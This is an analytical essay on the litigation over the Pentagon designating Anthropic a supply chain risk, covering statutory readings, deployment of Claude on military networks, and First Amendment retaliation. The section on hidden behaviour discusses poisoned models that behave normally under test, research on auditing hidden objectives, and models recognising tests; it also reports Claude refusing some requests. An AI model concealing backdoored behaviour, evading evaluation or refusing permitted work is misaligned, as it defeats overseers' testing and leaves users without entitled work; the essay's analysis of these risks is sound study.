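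Joel Thayer's point about operational uncertainty, which he repeated in his America First Policy Institute response to Lin, comes closer to an explanation. It is the best practical reason for ignoring a supplier's motive, because a program that fails in battle endangers soldiers whatever the motive. But a commander can plan around a limit he has read in a contract, unlike a fault that someone has hidden from him. Openness therefore affects how dangerous a restriction is, as well as how blameworthy the supplier is.

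I think Henderson's reading of "manipulate" fits the natural meaning of the text better than the majority's, but the changes Congress made between 2010 and 2018 mean the majority's reading is not absurd.

### Three suppliers

Suppose three firms each offer the Pentagon a program that finds vehicles in satellite photographs.

- Openlimit, an American firm, forbids customers to use the program for choosing targets, and says so in its contract.
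- Quickpatch, also American, accepts any lawful use. It sends out a new version every month, and its engineers could secretly train one to overlook a certain kind of truck.
- Farhold accepts any lawful use as well, but a hostile foreign government controls its parent company.

No court has ruled on firms quite like these, so the answers below are predictions from each judge's reasoning.

| Firm | Section 3252, as Lin reads it | Section 4713, as the majority reads it | Section 4713, as Henderson reads it |
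|---|---|---|---|
| Openlimit | Not a risk | Probably a risk if it can build the limit into the program | Not a risk |
| Quickpatch | Not a risk without some reason to suspect it | Unclear | Probably not a risk without some reason to suspect it |
| Farhold | A risk | A risk | A risk |

Farhold is the case that Congress had in mind, and the judges would probably have little disagreement about it. The Secretary's powers would still depend on the statute he used. Under Section 3252 he could keep Farhold's program out of intelligence and weapons systems, while under Section 4713 he could also keep it off an office computer that managed parking at a base.

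Quickpatch is a harder case because it is unclear how much evidence of possible sabotage the Pentagon needs before it can call the company a risk. Secretly training the program to miss trucks would be sabotage under both statutes. Lin would not accept the ability to tamper as sufficient evidence, because almost every software company has it. The majority did not have to decide this, since Anthropic had openly restricted its model and Claude had already refused some requests. If the Pentagon learned that a foreign spy service was paying one of Quickpatch's engineers, the firm would probably count as a risk on all three readings.

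For Openlimit, the result depends entirely on the judge. If it rewrites its program so that it will not mark targets, and explains the change in the manual, then on the majority's reading it has manipulated the program to deny a function. To Henderson, it has made a product with fewer features, which the Pentagon can decline to buy. Openlimit is also worse off than Quickpatch under the majority's rule, even though the Pentagon knows exactly what Openlimit's program will not do and has to take Quickpatch's program on trust.

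### How much depended on wording, and how much on deference

Both sides had told the D.C. Circuit that the two statutes were separate. In its April brief, Anthropic (2026) described Section 3252 as a "different statutory authority" from the one at issue in Washington. The government made the same argument after Lin's August ruling. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) quotes its argument that the designations were "distinct agency actions" and that Anthropic's victory in California therefore did not help it in Washington.

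Katsas and Rao agreed. According to Bot Mutiny, they wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under what they regarded as the narrower definition, but that her decision did not control a case under the broader one. This is a notable concession, because the majority could have said that Lin had failed to respect the Pentagon's judgement but relied on the difference in wording instead.

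The wording therefore explains how the two judgments can both stand, but it doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Henderson was reading the same words as Katsas and reached a conclusion close to Lin's. Henderson and Lin both started from the purpose of the law and the hostile verbs in the list, while the majority started from dictionary definitions.

Deference played a smaller role in interpreting the definitions than the government's arguments might suggest. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may not adopt an agency's reading just because the text is unclear. Judges can still defer to an agency's factual predictions. The majority said that "assessments of national security" call for "more deference," but according to CCIA's page references, that statement is on page 17 of the opinion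 and the analysis of the definition is on pages 23 to 32. Lin wrote that the government would lose on the definition even with the greatest possible deference.

Henderson was evidently willing to defer to the Pentagon on some matters, but not on what the statute means. She sat on the panel that denied Anthropic a stay in April. The judges were reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI during a war, and the docket notes no dissent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that the panel's order already identified Anthropic's refusal as the reason for the designation.

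The judges also don't divide neatly by party. Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, who the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* says have leaned heavily towards national security concerns in the past. But George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson, as Bloomberg Government notes.

Judicial deference matters much more once a court adopts the broad definition. If nearly any AI developer can count as a supply chain risk, the main limit left in Section 4713 is the Secretary's own finding that excluding the company is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. That finding is a prediction about national security, the area where judges defer most. On Lin's or Henderson's reading, the Pentagon must first point to some sign of hostile interference, and a court can check whether it has one.

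## Could Anthropic alter or disable Claude inside military systems?

In his memo of 2 March, Michael argued that hostile interference was a risk because Anthropic could access Claude while soldiers were using it. Anthropic submitted sworn evidence that it could not, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The two sides then disputed whether Anthropic could train a future version of Claude to misbehave in secret, and whether the Pentagon would notice. Any AI company could attempt this, and testing makes it harder to hide but cannot rule it out.

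### How Claude reaches a military network

Most of the public evidence about the process comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew heavily on his declaration in its August order. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, supplied a second declaration, which deals more with how language models work and go wrong.

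Anthropic has the most control during training. A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the model gives useful answers. Further training teaches Claude to follow human intentions and values more reliably. If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some task, that tendency is spread through the weights, so a customer can't simply find it and delete it.

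Anthropic then delivers the finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no further part in the deployment. The Pentagon and the cloud company that will host the model both test it. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate its future work, and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for models. For example, if Claude were going to summarise intelligence reports, they might compare its summaries with an analyst's. The model must pass these tests before anyone can use it in operations.

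After approval, the model's weights stay the same however long the military uses it. Anthropic cannot send out a small correction overnight, as the maker of a phone app can. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it completely, and the new model goes through the same tests.

| Stage | Who controls it | What Anthropic can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | Everything about the model, including what it tends to refuse |
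| Delivery | Anthropic, then the Pentagon or a contractor | It supplies the finished model |
| Testing | The cloud provider and the Pentagon | It answers their feedback and requests but does not run or supervise the tests |
| Approval | The Pentagon | It has no say |
| Use | The Pentagon | It cannot read prompts, change the model or shut it down |
| Replacement | Anthropic trains the new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it | It can offer a different model but cannot install one |

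Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, so it cannot use them to monitor the customer. The scores also do not affect Claude's answers, even when a prompt scores high, as an officer's request for help planning a raid might. The commercial version of Claude has much stronger safeguards, which look for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

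Michael feared that Anthropic would act "if it feels that its 'redlines' are crossed," but the company sees neither the prompts nor the scores, so it would not know this had happened unless someone told it.

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, and no independent expert checked his account for the court. But the Pentagon runs these networks and was best placed to show that he was wrong. It didn't try, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing in their request for summary judgment. The administrative record contained nothing on how the technology worked, so Lin accepted his declaration as background even though it wasn't part of that record.

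The evidence concerns models deployed on the Pentagon's systems. A defence contractor may also use the commercial version of Claude in its own office, where Anthropic's safeguards can interrupt the work and Anthropic probably has more control generally. This limit matters more in the Washington case than in the California one, because Section 4713 also covers ordinary office technology. Ramasamy's account therefore does not address every concern the Pentagon might have had under that statute.

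### Shutting Claude off during an operation

Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation." The danger he stressed most was that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." A program that soldiers relied on might then stop working or give them bad answers.

He went further in the declaration he signed on 17 March, after Anthropic had sued, calling it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during a military operation. This prediction assumes that Anthropic had the means to do so.

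Lin found nothing in the record that described those means, even in general terms. Ramasamy had sworn that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, and the government did not claim to have evidence that it could. Lin treated this as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded," and said the Pentagon's assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of Anthropic's technology.

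It was reasonable for an official to ask about this, because plenty of modern software stops working if it cannot contact its maker's servers, and a commander should know whether a supplier can switch off his equipment. But the Pentagon's engineers, or the contractors who installed Claude, could presumably have told Michael the answer in an afternoon, so the mistake is hard to excuse in an office that claimed special expertise in AI.

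Anthropic does have longer-term power over the military, because it can refuse to supply the next model or to help when something goes wrong with the current one. Over a year or two, that could leave the Pentagon with an outdated product. But it would not cut off a unit in the middle of a battle, and the Pentagon would have time to find another supplier.

### Drift

Michael also warned of "drift," in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. On this account, the model could get worse without anyone intending it, perhaps too slowly for its users to notice.

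Ramasamy's evidence rules out this version of the danger, because Anthropic cannot feed new data into a deployed model. The military keeps using the same weights that passed the Pentagon's tests. Claude's answers still vary by chance from day to day, but that doesn't mean the model has changed.

Engineers do use the word "drift" for a real problem, in which a model becomes less accurate because the world changes and the model does not. A program that learned to recognise an enemy's trucks will do worse once the enemy buys new ones. Static models are especially prone to this, but the supplier does not cause it, and a model from OpenAI or xAI would have the same problem. The remedy is to install a newer model, which raises the third danger.

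By the summary judgment stage the government had stopped arguing about drift.

### How the government's argument changed

The change began within a week, when Michael signed a second declaration on 24 March that included a section on Anthropic's access to and control of its model on Pentagon systems. In that section, he no longer claimed that the company might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, and discussed only the risk from model updates.

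At the Washington hearing on 19 May, Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle still said Anthropic was demanding "an operational veto." But her concern about the software, according to Bloomberg Government, was that it might contain "red line" restrictions "that the government isn't aware of." In the summary judgment briefs in California, the government called the threat "model poisoning." It also told Lin that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern."

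Lin counted this against the government. She reasoned that if Pentagon officials had really believed in March that a supplier could disable Claude in combat, that belief should have been central to their case. Yet Michael left it out of his account seven days after swearing to it. The changing explanation, the rushed paperwork and the procedural defects together persuaded her that the stated reasons were a pretext.

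A kinder explanation is that Michael was wrong about the technology, learned better and corrected himself. The government also did not invent its later argument for the lawsuit, because Michael had already mentioned in his memo that an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" might introduce weaknesses that were hard to detect, although Lin thought this was a secondary point in the memo.

An honest mistake about the main danger wouldn't save the designation in California, because most of the Pentagon's original reasons would still lack support. But it does weaken the inference that Michael was acting in bad faith, because an official inventing a security threat would have been foolish to choose one that Anthropic could disprove so easily.

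### A future version with hidden behaviour

A poisoned model, in the sense the government now uses, would behave normally while the Pentagon tested it but badly in situations its makers had chosen. For example, it might leave certain people out of a surveillance search or give subtly worse advice about a type of weapon. Anthropic would not need access to the model after delivery for this to happen, so Ramasamy's evidence about access does not address this possibility.

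Lin gave three answers. The first was that many other suppliers could try the same thing, so the danger was no reason for the government to single out Anthropic. This point also shaped her reading of the statute.

Her second answer was that the Pentagon had tested the version of Claude it was using on the kinds of tasks it planned to give the model. The government offered no evidence that such tests would miss a weakness Anthropic had planted. Michael said in his second declaration that the department was auditing its existing Anthropic software for "malicious or unintended" intrusions. By August, the government had still not claimed that the audit had found any.

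Finally, Lin pointed out that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. A version that Anthropic has not yet delivered cannot hurt anyone, so she saw no emergency. If officials distrust the next version, they can test it longer or decline to install it.

Lin held only that the government had not shown the tests to be inadequate. She did not find that they would catch every hidden behaviour, and the research suggests that they would not.

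### How much testing can rule out

Testing can miss a fault partly because the fault may be rare. Ten thousand randomly chosen tests would almost certainly reveal a fault that appears in one situation out of every thousand, but they would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that appears in one out of every million. Somebody who wanted to hide a fault would prefer the rarer kind.

Anthropic's own research gives the government's argument some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the aim was. Three teams found it. The fourth failed, and was the only one that had to work from the model's answers without its weights or training data.

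The tests Ramasamy describes also rely mainly on prompts and answers, as the team that failed did. The comparison is rough, because the teams had only a few days, while the Pentagon could take months and make deeper access a condition of buying. But Hegseth's 30-day target for installing new models leaves his testers much less time than a suspicious customer would want.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, even if nobody has trained it to deceive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

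The Pentagon has one advantage over the teams in Marks's experiment because Anthropic has said publicly what it objects to. Testers who fear that Claude is secretly biased against autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance know where to start looking. They would not have that clue if a supplier had accepted every term and kept its objections private.

The government is right that an ordinary test cannot certify a model as free of hidden behaviour, and Lin did not say otherwise. But the same uncertainty applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic. It is a good argument for testing every model the military buys more strictly and for requiring suppliers to disclose more about how they train them. To justify excluding one supplier, the Pentagon also needs a reason to think that supplier is more likely than the others to cheat.

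### "A fundamental black box"

The two judges who later formed the Washington majority were less willing to separate Anthropic from the general problem of unpredictable AI models. Bloomberg Government reports that at the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Katsas added that even with Anthropic's assurances, "the model is still unpredictable."

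"Black box" can mean two things in this dispute. Michael meant that Anthropic might have hidden something inside Claude. Katsas's remarks also cover a model that misbehaves without anyone intending it to, which can happen even if the supplier is honest.

Anthropic cannot easily deny that its model is unpredictable. Kaplan told the court that language models can give answers that, in the California order's paraphrase, "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them," and that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. The company had used the same fact to explain why Claude should not control weapons. Katsas could fairly ask, for the same reason, why the Pentagon must trust a product whose maker cannot fully predict its behavior.

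Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. That was a good answer to Michael's original memo but a weaker one to Katsas, who was also thinking about the next model. According to Axios, Katsas told Dunbar that the choice between the present model and the next hardly mattered, because the AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today" and everyone knew the Pentagon would need it.

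Katsas and Lin disagree about whether the Pentagon can refuse Anthropic's next model, a more basic question than how Claude is designed. Lin thinks the Pentagon can examine the model and turn it down. Katsas thinks the military can't do without it, so a customer who starts to depend on Anthropic today will have to trust it again every few months. Katsas is more realistic about how organisations use AI, since few of them would willingly stay on an old model while their rivals moved to better ones. But the military could get a good new model from another company. If the Pentagon distrusts Anthropic's next version, it can switch suppliers before installing it.

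In the D.C. Circuit majority's September opinion, Katsas relied mainly on Claude's built-in restrictions and past refusals. His reasoning did not depend on an off switch or a secret plan to poison Claude. The danger had become the fairly ordinary one that Claude might decline to do something important because of how Anthropic had trained it.

That is a sounder factual basis than Michael's, and none of Lin's findings about access contradicts it. A restriction that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery remains after the company loses access to the model. Deployed models never change, which helped Anthropic greatly against the claim of live interference, but it also means a model that refuses a user's requests will keep refusing them.

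But testing catches refusals much better than sabotage, because a refusal is visible. A tester who asks Claude Gov to do a hundred typical jobs will quickly learn which ones it won't do. Testers would still miss some refusals, because nobody can anticipate every request a soldier will make under pressure. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by keeping a second company's model available for urgent work, which would be wise whichever supplier it chose.

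## Were the government's measures punishment for speech?

A mistaken fear about software could explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude. It explains less well why the President ordered every other agency to stop, or why Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin concluded in August that the government was punishing the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. A month later Katsas and Rao concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

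The two courts disagreed about why the government took the measures. Both held that the Constitution protects what Anthropic said about AI, and both thought the measures were harsh enough to count as retaliation if speech was the reason for them.

### How a court tests for retaliation

The First Amendment bars the government from banning most speech and from using its other powers to punish someone for speaking. For example, although a city may close a restaurant that has rats in the kitchen, it may not send in inspectors because the owner wrote a rude letter about the mayor.

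Lin applied the Ninth Circuit's test. Anthropic had to prove that:

1. it had engaged in activity that the Constitution protects;
2. the government's actions would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing that activity;
3. the activity was "a substantial motivating factor" in what the government did.

Speech does not have to be the only motive. Once a company has proved all three elements, the government must show that it would have acted the same way without any wish to retaliate. In the restaurant case, the city wins if it inspects every kitchen on that street each March, however angry the mayor was. Under the precedents Lin followed, it does not win just by showing that it had the power to inspect.

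The government did not dispute the second element, so the parties argued about the other two and about what would have happened if Anthropic had kept quiet.

### Refusing a term and explaining the refusal

The government told Lin that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue." On this view, Anthropic made a business decision when it rejected a contract clause, and the Pentagon made one in response. A contractor that refuses a term may lose the contract, and the loss does not become censorship because the contractor explained its refusal publicly. Otherwise, any contractor could escape the consequences of hard bargaining by explaining its position publicly.

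*Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the constitutional law blog Dorf on Law, accepts that a company's refusal to take part in something it thinks wrong is an act, and that a government penalising the act is not necessarily attacking the company's speech. But the post also calls the insults from Trump and Hegseth "essentially admissions" that they disliked what Anthropic expressed.

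Lin held that the First Amendment protects both the reasons Amodei gave Hegseth in person for Anthropic's refusal and what he later wrote publicly about the dispute. She therefore did not have to decide whether the refusal itself was speech. In her view, Amodei's statements concerned the proper limit on the government's use of frontier AI, which is a much larger subject than one contract. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), which protected people who had picketed near a soldier's funeral, the Supreme Court put speech on public questions on "the highest rung" of First Amendment values.

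She relied on two other Supreme Court decisions to reject the idea that speech loses this protection in a commercial setting. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court held that a state could not make public employees pay fees to a union they had not joined. It reasoned in part that a union bargaining with a government over pay and benefits is speaking about public spending, a matter of great public concern. Contract talks can therefore contain protected speech. *Janus* does not require a government to accept the other side's proposals, so it helps Anthropic only with the first element.

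*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is closer to the facts of this dispute. The gun rights group accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing banks and insurers to drop it because she disliked its advocacy. Vullo answered that she had acted against business practices, some of which broke state insurance law. The justices unanimously held that the group had a valid claim if its allegations were true, since an official may not suppress speech by pressuring the speaker's business partners. Hegseth's contractor ban also worked through Anthropic's business partners. But the justices had to assume that the group was right about Vullo's motive, while the two sides here dispute the government's motive.

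Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, proposes a further claim based on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a website designer to create wedding sites expressing a message she rejected. Such a claim could protect Anthropic's refusal itself, so the government could no longer defend itself by saying it had only reacted to a refusal.

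It is hard to show that the Pentagon demanded any expression from Anthropic. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of the July hearing, reports that Justice Department lawyer James Harlow said the Pentagon had never asked for a special model and wanted to use the existing one without outside limits. Özden's argument would better fit Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, because the government might have tried to use the Act to make Anthropic retrain Claude.

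Lin also did not rule on two of Anthropic's own theories, that the government had discriminated against the company's viewpoint and that it had punished the company for petitioning the government.

### What officials wrote about their reasons

Officials rarely write down an unlawful motive, so people who claim retaliation usually rely on indirect evidence, typically a penalty soon after the speech and an official's hostility to it. Calvert (2026) argued in *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*, a March article for the American Enterprise Institute, that the posts of 27 February would probably help the company if it could prove its other allegations.

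Lin found both clues in the posts by Hegseth and Trump. The posts came the day after Amodei published his refusal, and they used phrases that have little to do with whether software is safe. Hegseth denounced "sanctimonious rhetoric," "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology," and wrote that Anthropic's stance was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles." Trump called the company's people "Leftwing nut jobs."

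Both men also accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Her reading is plausible, but in the same sentence Trump accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution." Terms of service are contract terms, so at least part of his complaint was about the contract.

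She also thought it made little sense to announce the penalty on social media, before the formal process had begun, unless the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. This is weaker evidence, since Trump often announces policy that way.

The Michael memo is more damaging to the government because it is a staff paper written to justify a legal finding, and Michael had no need to impress an audience. He wrote that he distrusted Anthropic partly because it had "opted to publicly spat with DoW." He also cited "the public statements of Anthropic's CEO and others associated with the company," and he listed the company's hostility in the press among the events that he said had turned a manageable negotiation into a security threat. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called these passages "direct evidence" of motive.

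Lin overstated slightly when she wrote that the memo based the finding "principally" on Anthropic's publicity. Michael listed three other causes, including the usage limits and the executive's question about a military operation. But Anthropic had to show only that speech was a substantial motive, and Michael explicitly said that the company's public statements had raised the risk.

The government's best reply is that officials may use speech as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent. Similarly, a bank does not censor a guard if it declines to hire him because he praised bank robbers. Harlow made a similar argument in July. He said that Anthropic had told the public about the negotiations, that Michael was concerned about how it would safeguard classified details, and that Amodei's leaked staff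 memo showed hostility to the Pentagon's leaders. He said all of this helped officials judge whether the company was a partner or an adversary.

That argument is weak because nothing Anthropic had said suggested sabotage. It had said that Claude was too unreliable to control weapons and that mass surveillance was wrong, and it had offered to help with the handover. The point about discretion is stronger, because a supplier that discusses its negotiations publicly might be careless with other confidences. But the Pentagon talked to reporters too. In January and February, newspapers quoted Hegseth on the dispute, and Amodei complained to Michael about senior officials' public statements.

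Lin worried that, under the government's reasoning, criticism could show that a contractor was untrustworthy and untrustworthiness could justify excluding it, so in practice the government could exclude its critics. She asked Harlow whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. Harlow said the Supreme Court had never recognised a bare dislike of criticism as a legitimate interest, but he would not answer yes or no. Lin thought the answer was obvious, though a careful lawyer might well avoid committing his client to an answer about a future case.

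### Would a silent refusal have ended the same way?

Once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway. The government's lawyers wrote that if the company had refused the term "without making any public statements, DoW still would have assessed the same risk."

The government's lawyers had some good evidence that the measures were not punishment for speech. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. The government did not penalise the company for Amodei's long essay in January. Officials also kept negotiating after Anthropic publicly criticised their position, which the lawyers said officials would not have done "if this were really about speech."

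Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February also helps the government's case, because it concerned only the contract term. By Heck's account, Hegseth did not tell Amodei to retract anything or stop giving interviews, and the threat implied that a company that signed could keep speaking publicly.

| Period | Anthropic's position on the contract term | Its public statements | What the Pentagon did |
|---|---|---|---|
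| 2024 to summer 2025 | The Pentagon had not yet asked for the term | General advocacy of AI safety | Gave Anthropic more work |
| Autumn 2025 | Refused in private | General advocacy of AI safety | Kept negotiating |
| January to 23 February 2026 | Refused in private | Amodei's essay and interview, while the press reported on the talks | Kept negotiating, while an unnamed official warned that Anthropic would pay a price |
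| 24 to 27 February 2026 | Refused finally | Amodei's statement rejecting the demand | Issued the ultimatum, then the two posts |

Anthropic never gave a final refusal without publicizing it, so there is no direct evidence of how the government would have responded to one. The closest case is autumn 2025, when Anthropic refused during negotiations and the Pentagon kept talking, but the Pentagon may have responded differently to a refusal that outlasted a deadline. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and the company's most direct public criticism of the demand, so the timing of the government's measures fits both punishment for speech and a response to the refusal itself.

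Lin resolved the uncertainty against the government, which had the burden of proof. The two limits had been in force for two years without causing any distrust, and the record did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. She also treated the government's later argument about secret tampering as a concession that signing would not have protected the company.

That last inference is weak, because Hegseth had offered Anthropic that same way out three days earlier. His lawyers' arguments months later do not change what he would have done if Amodei had signed.

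The size of the government's response is better evidence for her view. Anthropic might well have lost its Pentagon contract, and perhaps its work as a subcontractor, even if it had refused silently. But a quiet disagreement over one clause seems much less likely to have led the President to cut the company off from the Treasury and the State Department, or Hegseth to forbid a boot maker to use Claude.

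Lin and the government drew opposite conclusions from the continued negotiations. She saw two separate efforts, with Michael exchanging drafts by email and Hegseth and Trump preparing a public punishment. She thought the government would probably have made a quiet deal once it had made an example of Anthropic. That would mean it could accept the company's private bargaining position but objected to the publicity.

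### Conduct that did not fit a fear of sabotage

Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. A court may infer from a false official reason, called a pretext, that the official is hiding an unlawful one. She had already noted that the government changed its account of the technical danger during the lawsuit. According to Parloff, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, called this change powerful evidence of pretext at the July hearing. Lin found more evidence of pretext in the government's conduct before and after the designation. The earliest example was Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

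Michael's "very close" email of 4 March is harder to explain, because two days earlier he had called the risk from Anthropic "fully mature" in his memo. If Michael thought the company might endanger soldiers' lives by tampering with its model, better contract wording would not have protected them.

Other agencies besides the National Security Agency also took a later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before any outsider could use the model, and it offered national security customers free help securing critical software. According to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office was drafting rules to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA had begun to deploy it.

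Lin asked in July whether any of the agencies had expanded their use of Claude. Harlow objected that the question sought sensitive information and concerned events after the decision, and said he was not authorised to give a substantive answer. His objection about timing has some merit, because Mythos was a new product and much of the interest came from outside the Pentagon. Officials may also accept a risk for a tool they badly need.

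Together these episodes make it hard to believe that officials seriously expected sabotage, but they do not show that speech was the real reason for the designation. The Pentagon may have been using it to pressure Anthropic into accepting its contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum and Michael's optimism on 4 March fit that explanation at least as well as they fit a wish to silence Amodei. An official who used a security statute as a bargaining tool would probably violate the statute, but he would not be retaliating for speech. Anthropic's First Amendment claim therefore depends on the remarks about rhetoric and the press as well as on the contradictions.

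### The looser rule for government contractors

The government argued that Lin should have used the more lenient test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An Illinois school board had fired Marvin Pickering, a teacher, after he wrote to a newspaper criticising how it raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for him but recognised that a government needs more control over its employees' speech than over other people's. A court therefore weighs the employee's interest in speaking on a public question against the government's interest in running its services well.

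The Court extended this test to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The justices held that the First Amendment protected him too, subject to the same weighing of interests.

Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply to Anthropic because the government had gone far beyond managing a contract. The county in *Umbehr* stopped paying a man to collect its rubbish, but did not forbid every other business in Kansas to deal with him. Trump and Hegseth had barred Anthropic from all federal work and, on the face of Hegseth's post, from all trade with military contractors. They had also made a public example of the company, a tactic that works by frightening others. Lin considered this an exercise of sovereign power, which a government uses to regulate its citizens,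 and so saw no reason to give the government the extra latitude it has as an employer.

Harlow conceded part of this at the hearing. Lin asked him to imagine that officials cut off a drone company and also put up a billboard warning everyone else not to do business with it. Harlow agreed the warning would move towards regulation. But he said Hegseth had no legal authority for a ban that broad, and that the formal letter of 3 March had narrowed it. Mongan answered that the post was still public. He added that supplying frontier AI to the military is nothing like being an employee, and that procurement law already tells the government how to manage its contractors.

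Lin's reasoning fits the two posts better than it fits the Section 3252 designation, which on its own looks more like a decision about whom to buy from. Her decision to judge all three measures together therefore mattered a great deal. She wrote, citing the transcript, that the government had conceded that a court must do so. Harlow sounds less willing to concede this in Parloff's live notes, where he says that the defendants are "not a monolith" and that the President and the Secretary have different powers.

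It is not clear that separating them would have helped the President. Lin said she saw nothing in the record from before 27 February about whether Anthropic posed a threat, and asked how she could know what Trump had seen. Harlow told her to judge the order by the text of the Truth Social post. In that post, Trump said Anthropic's "selfishness" over its terms endangered troops, but he did not mention sabotage.

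Lin held that Anthropic would also have won under *Pickering*. Its speech concerned a public question, so the government had to show that its interests outweighed the company's right to speak. National security is as weighty an interest as a government can claim, but the measures extended to agencies with no part in national security and private business with no connection to the military. The government offered no evidence that protecting the country required such broad measures. Its inconsistent conduct also counted against it here. Lin gave Anthropic judgment on this claim against every defendant except a few that had not taken part, such as the Social Security Administration and the National Endowment for the Arts.

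The hardest recent precedent for her was *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), a Ninth Circuit case about an executive order that took collective bargaining rights away from many federal workers on national security grounds. Talking points published with the order contained hostile remarks about unions, and the unions sued for retaliation. The court found the remarks insufficient because the order had a legitimate security basis and the President would have issued it anyway.

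Lin distinguished that case because the order contained no retaliatory language, whereas Trump and Hegseth put their insults in the same posts that imposed the penalties. The distinction is sound for the posts but weaker for the Section 3252 designation, because Hegseth's formal letter is dry and the complaints about the press appear in Michael's supporting memo. Still, a memo that gives the reasons for a decision is much better evidence of motive than a sheet of talking points.

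### The ruling in Washington

Katsas used a similar test in September, in a passage that Reason reprints. He wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on the safe use of AI and that excluding Claude was plainly an adverse action, but he could "discern no causal connection between the two."

Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual." He relied mainly on the sequence of events, as the government's lawyers had in California. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the talks failed. He dealt briefly with Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive has acted lawfully. He thought the rest of Hegseth's post supported the government, since it complained about how Anthropic did business and demanded access to its models "for every lawful purpose."

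The majority has good reasons to be cautious about rhetoric. Politicians often insult people, and if every insult could undo a decision, courts would spend their time judging political speeches. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Supreme Court upheld a restriction on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the President's earlier remarks about Muslims. But Hegseth's insults were part of the announcement itself, which makes them harder to set aside.

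The timeline is convincing evidence against the theory that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its general views on AI. Katsas describes the speech as "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology" in the introduction to the D.C. Circuit opinion, and Amodei had himself offered that explanation in his leaked memo. But Lin found that the government was reacting to Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand in the weeks before the deadline. A department may tolerate a supplier's essays about the future of democracy for years and still be furious when the supplier attacks its negotiating position in the newspapers. Its earlier tolerance is therefore little evidence of how it would react to such an attack. The passage in Reason does not discuss Michael's complaints about the press.

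Anthropic may have made the majority's task easier. The introduction to its April brief said that Hegseth had acted "because of the company's public statements and positions in contract negotiations." A judge could accept that he acted because of the negotiating positions and reject the claim that he acted because of the public statements. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes Anthropic's March stay motion as alleging retaliation for the company's refusal to remove safety limits from Claude, which is nearly the government's own account of what happened.

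Henderson dissented on the statute alone, so her opinion neither supports nor contradicts Lin on speech.

### Where the two courts differ

The two courts largely agree on what happened, including the ultimatum, the refusal and the angry post, but they disagree about Hegseth's reasons. The law treats those reasons as a question of fact, even though judges have to infer them.

Lin and Katsas applied slightly different legal tests. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted even without Anthropic's speech, while Katsas wrote that Anthropic had to prove that speech "caused" the exclusion. The difference matters in a close case, but Katsas saw no causal connection at all, so a different burden of proof would probably not have changed his mind.

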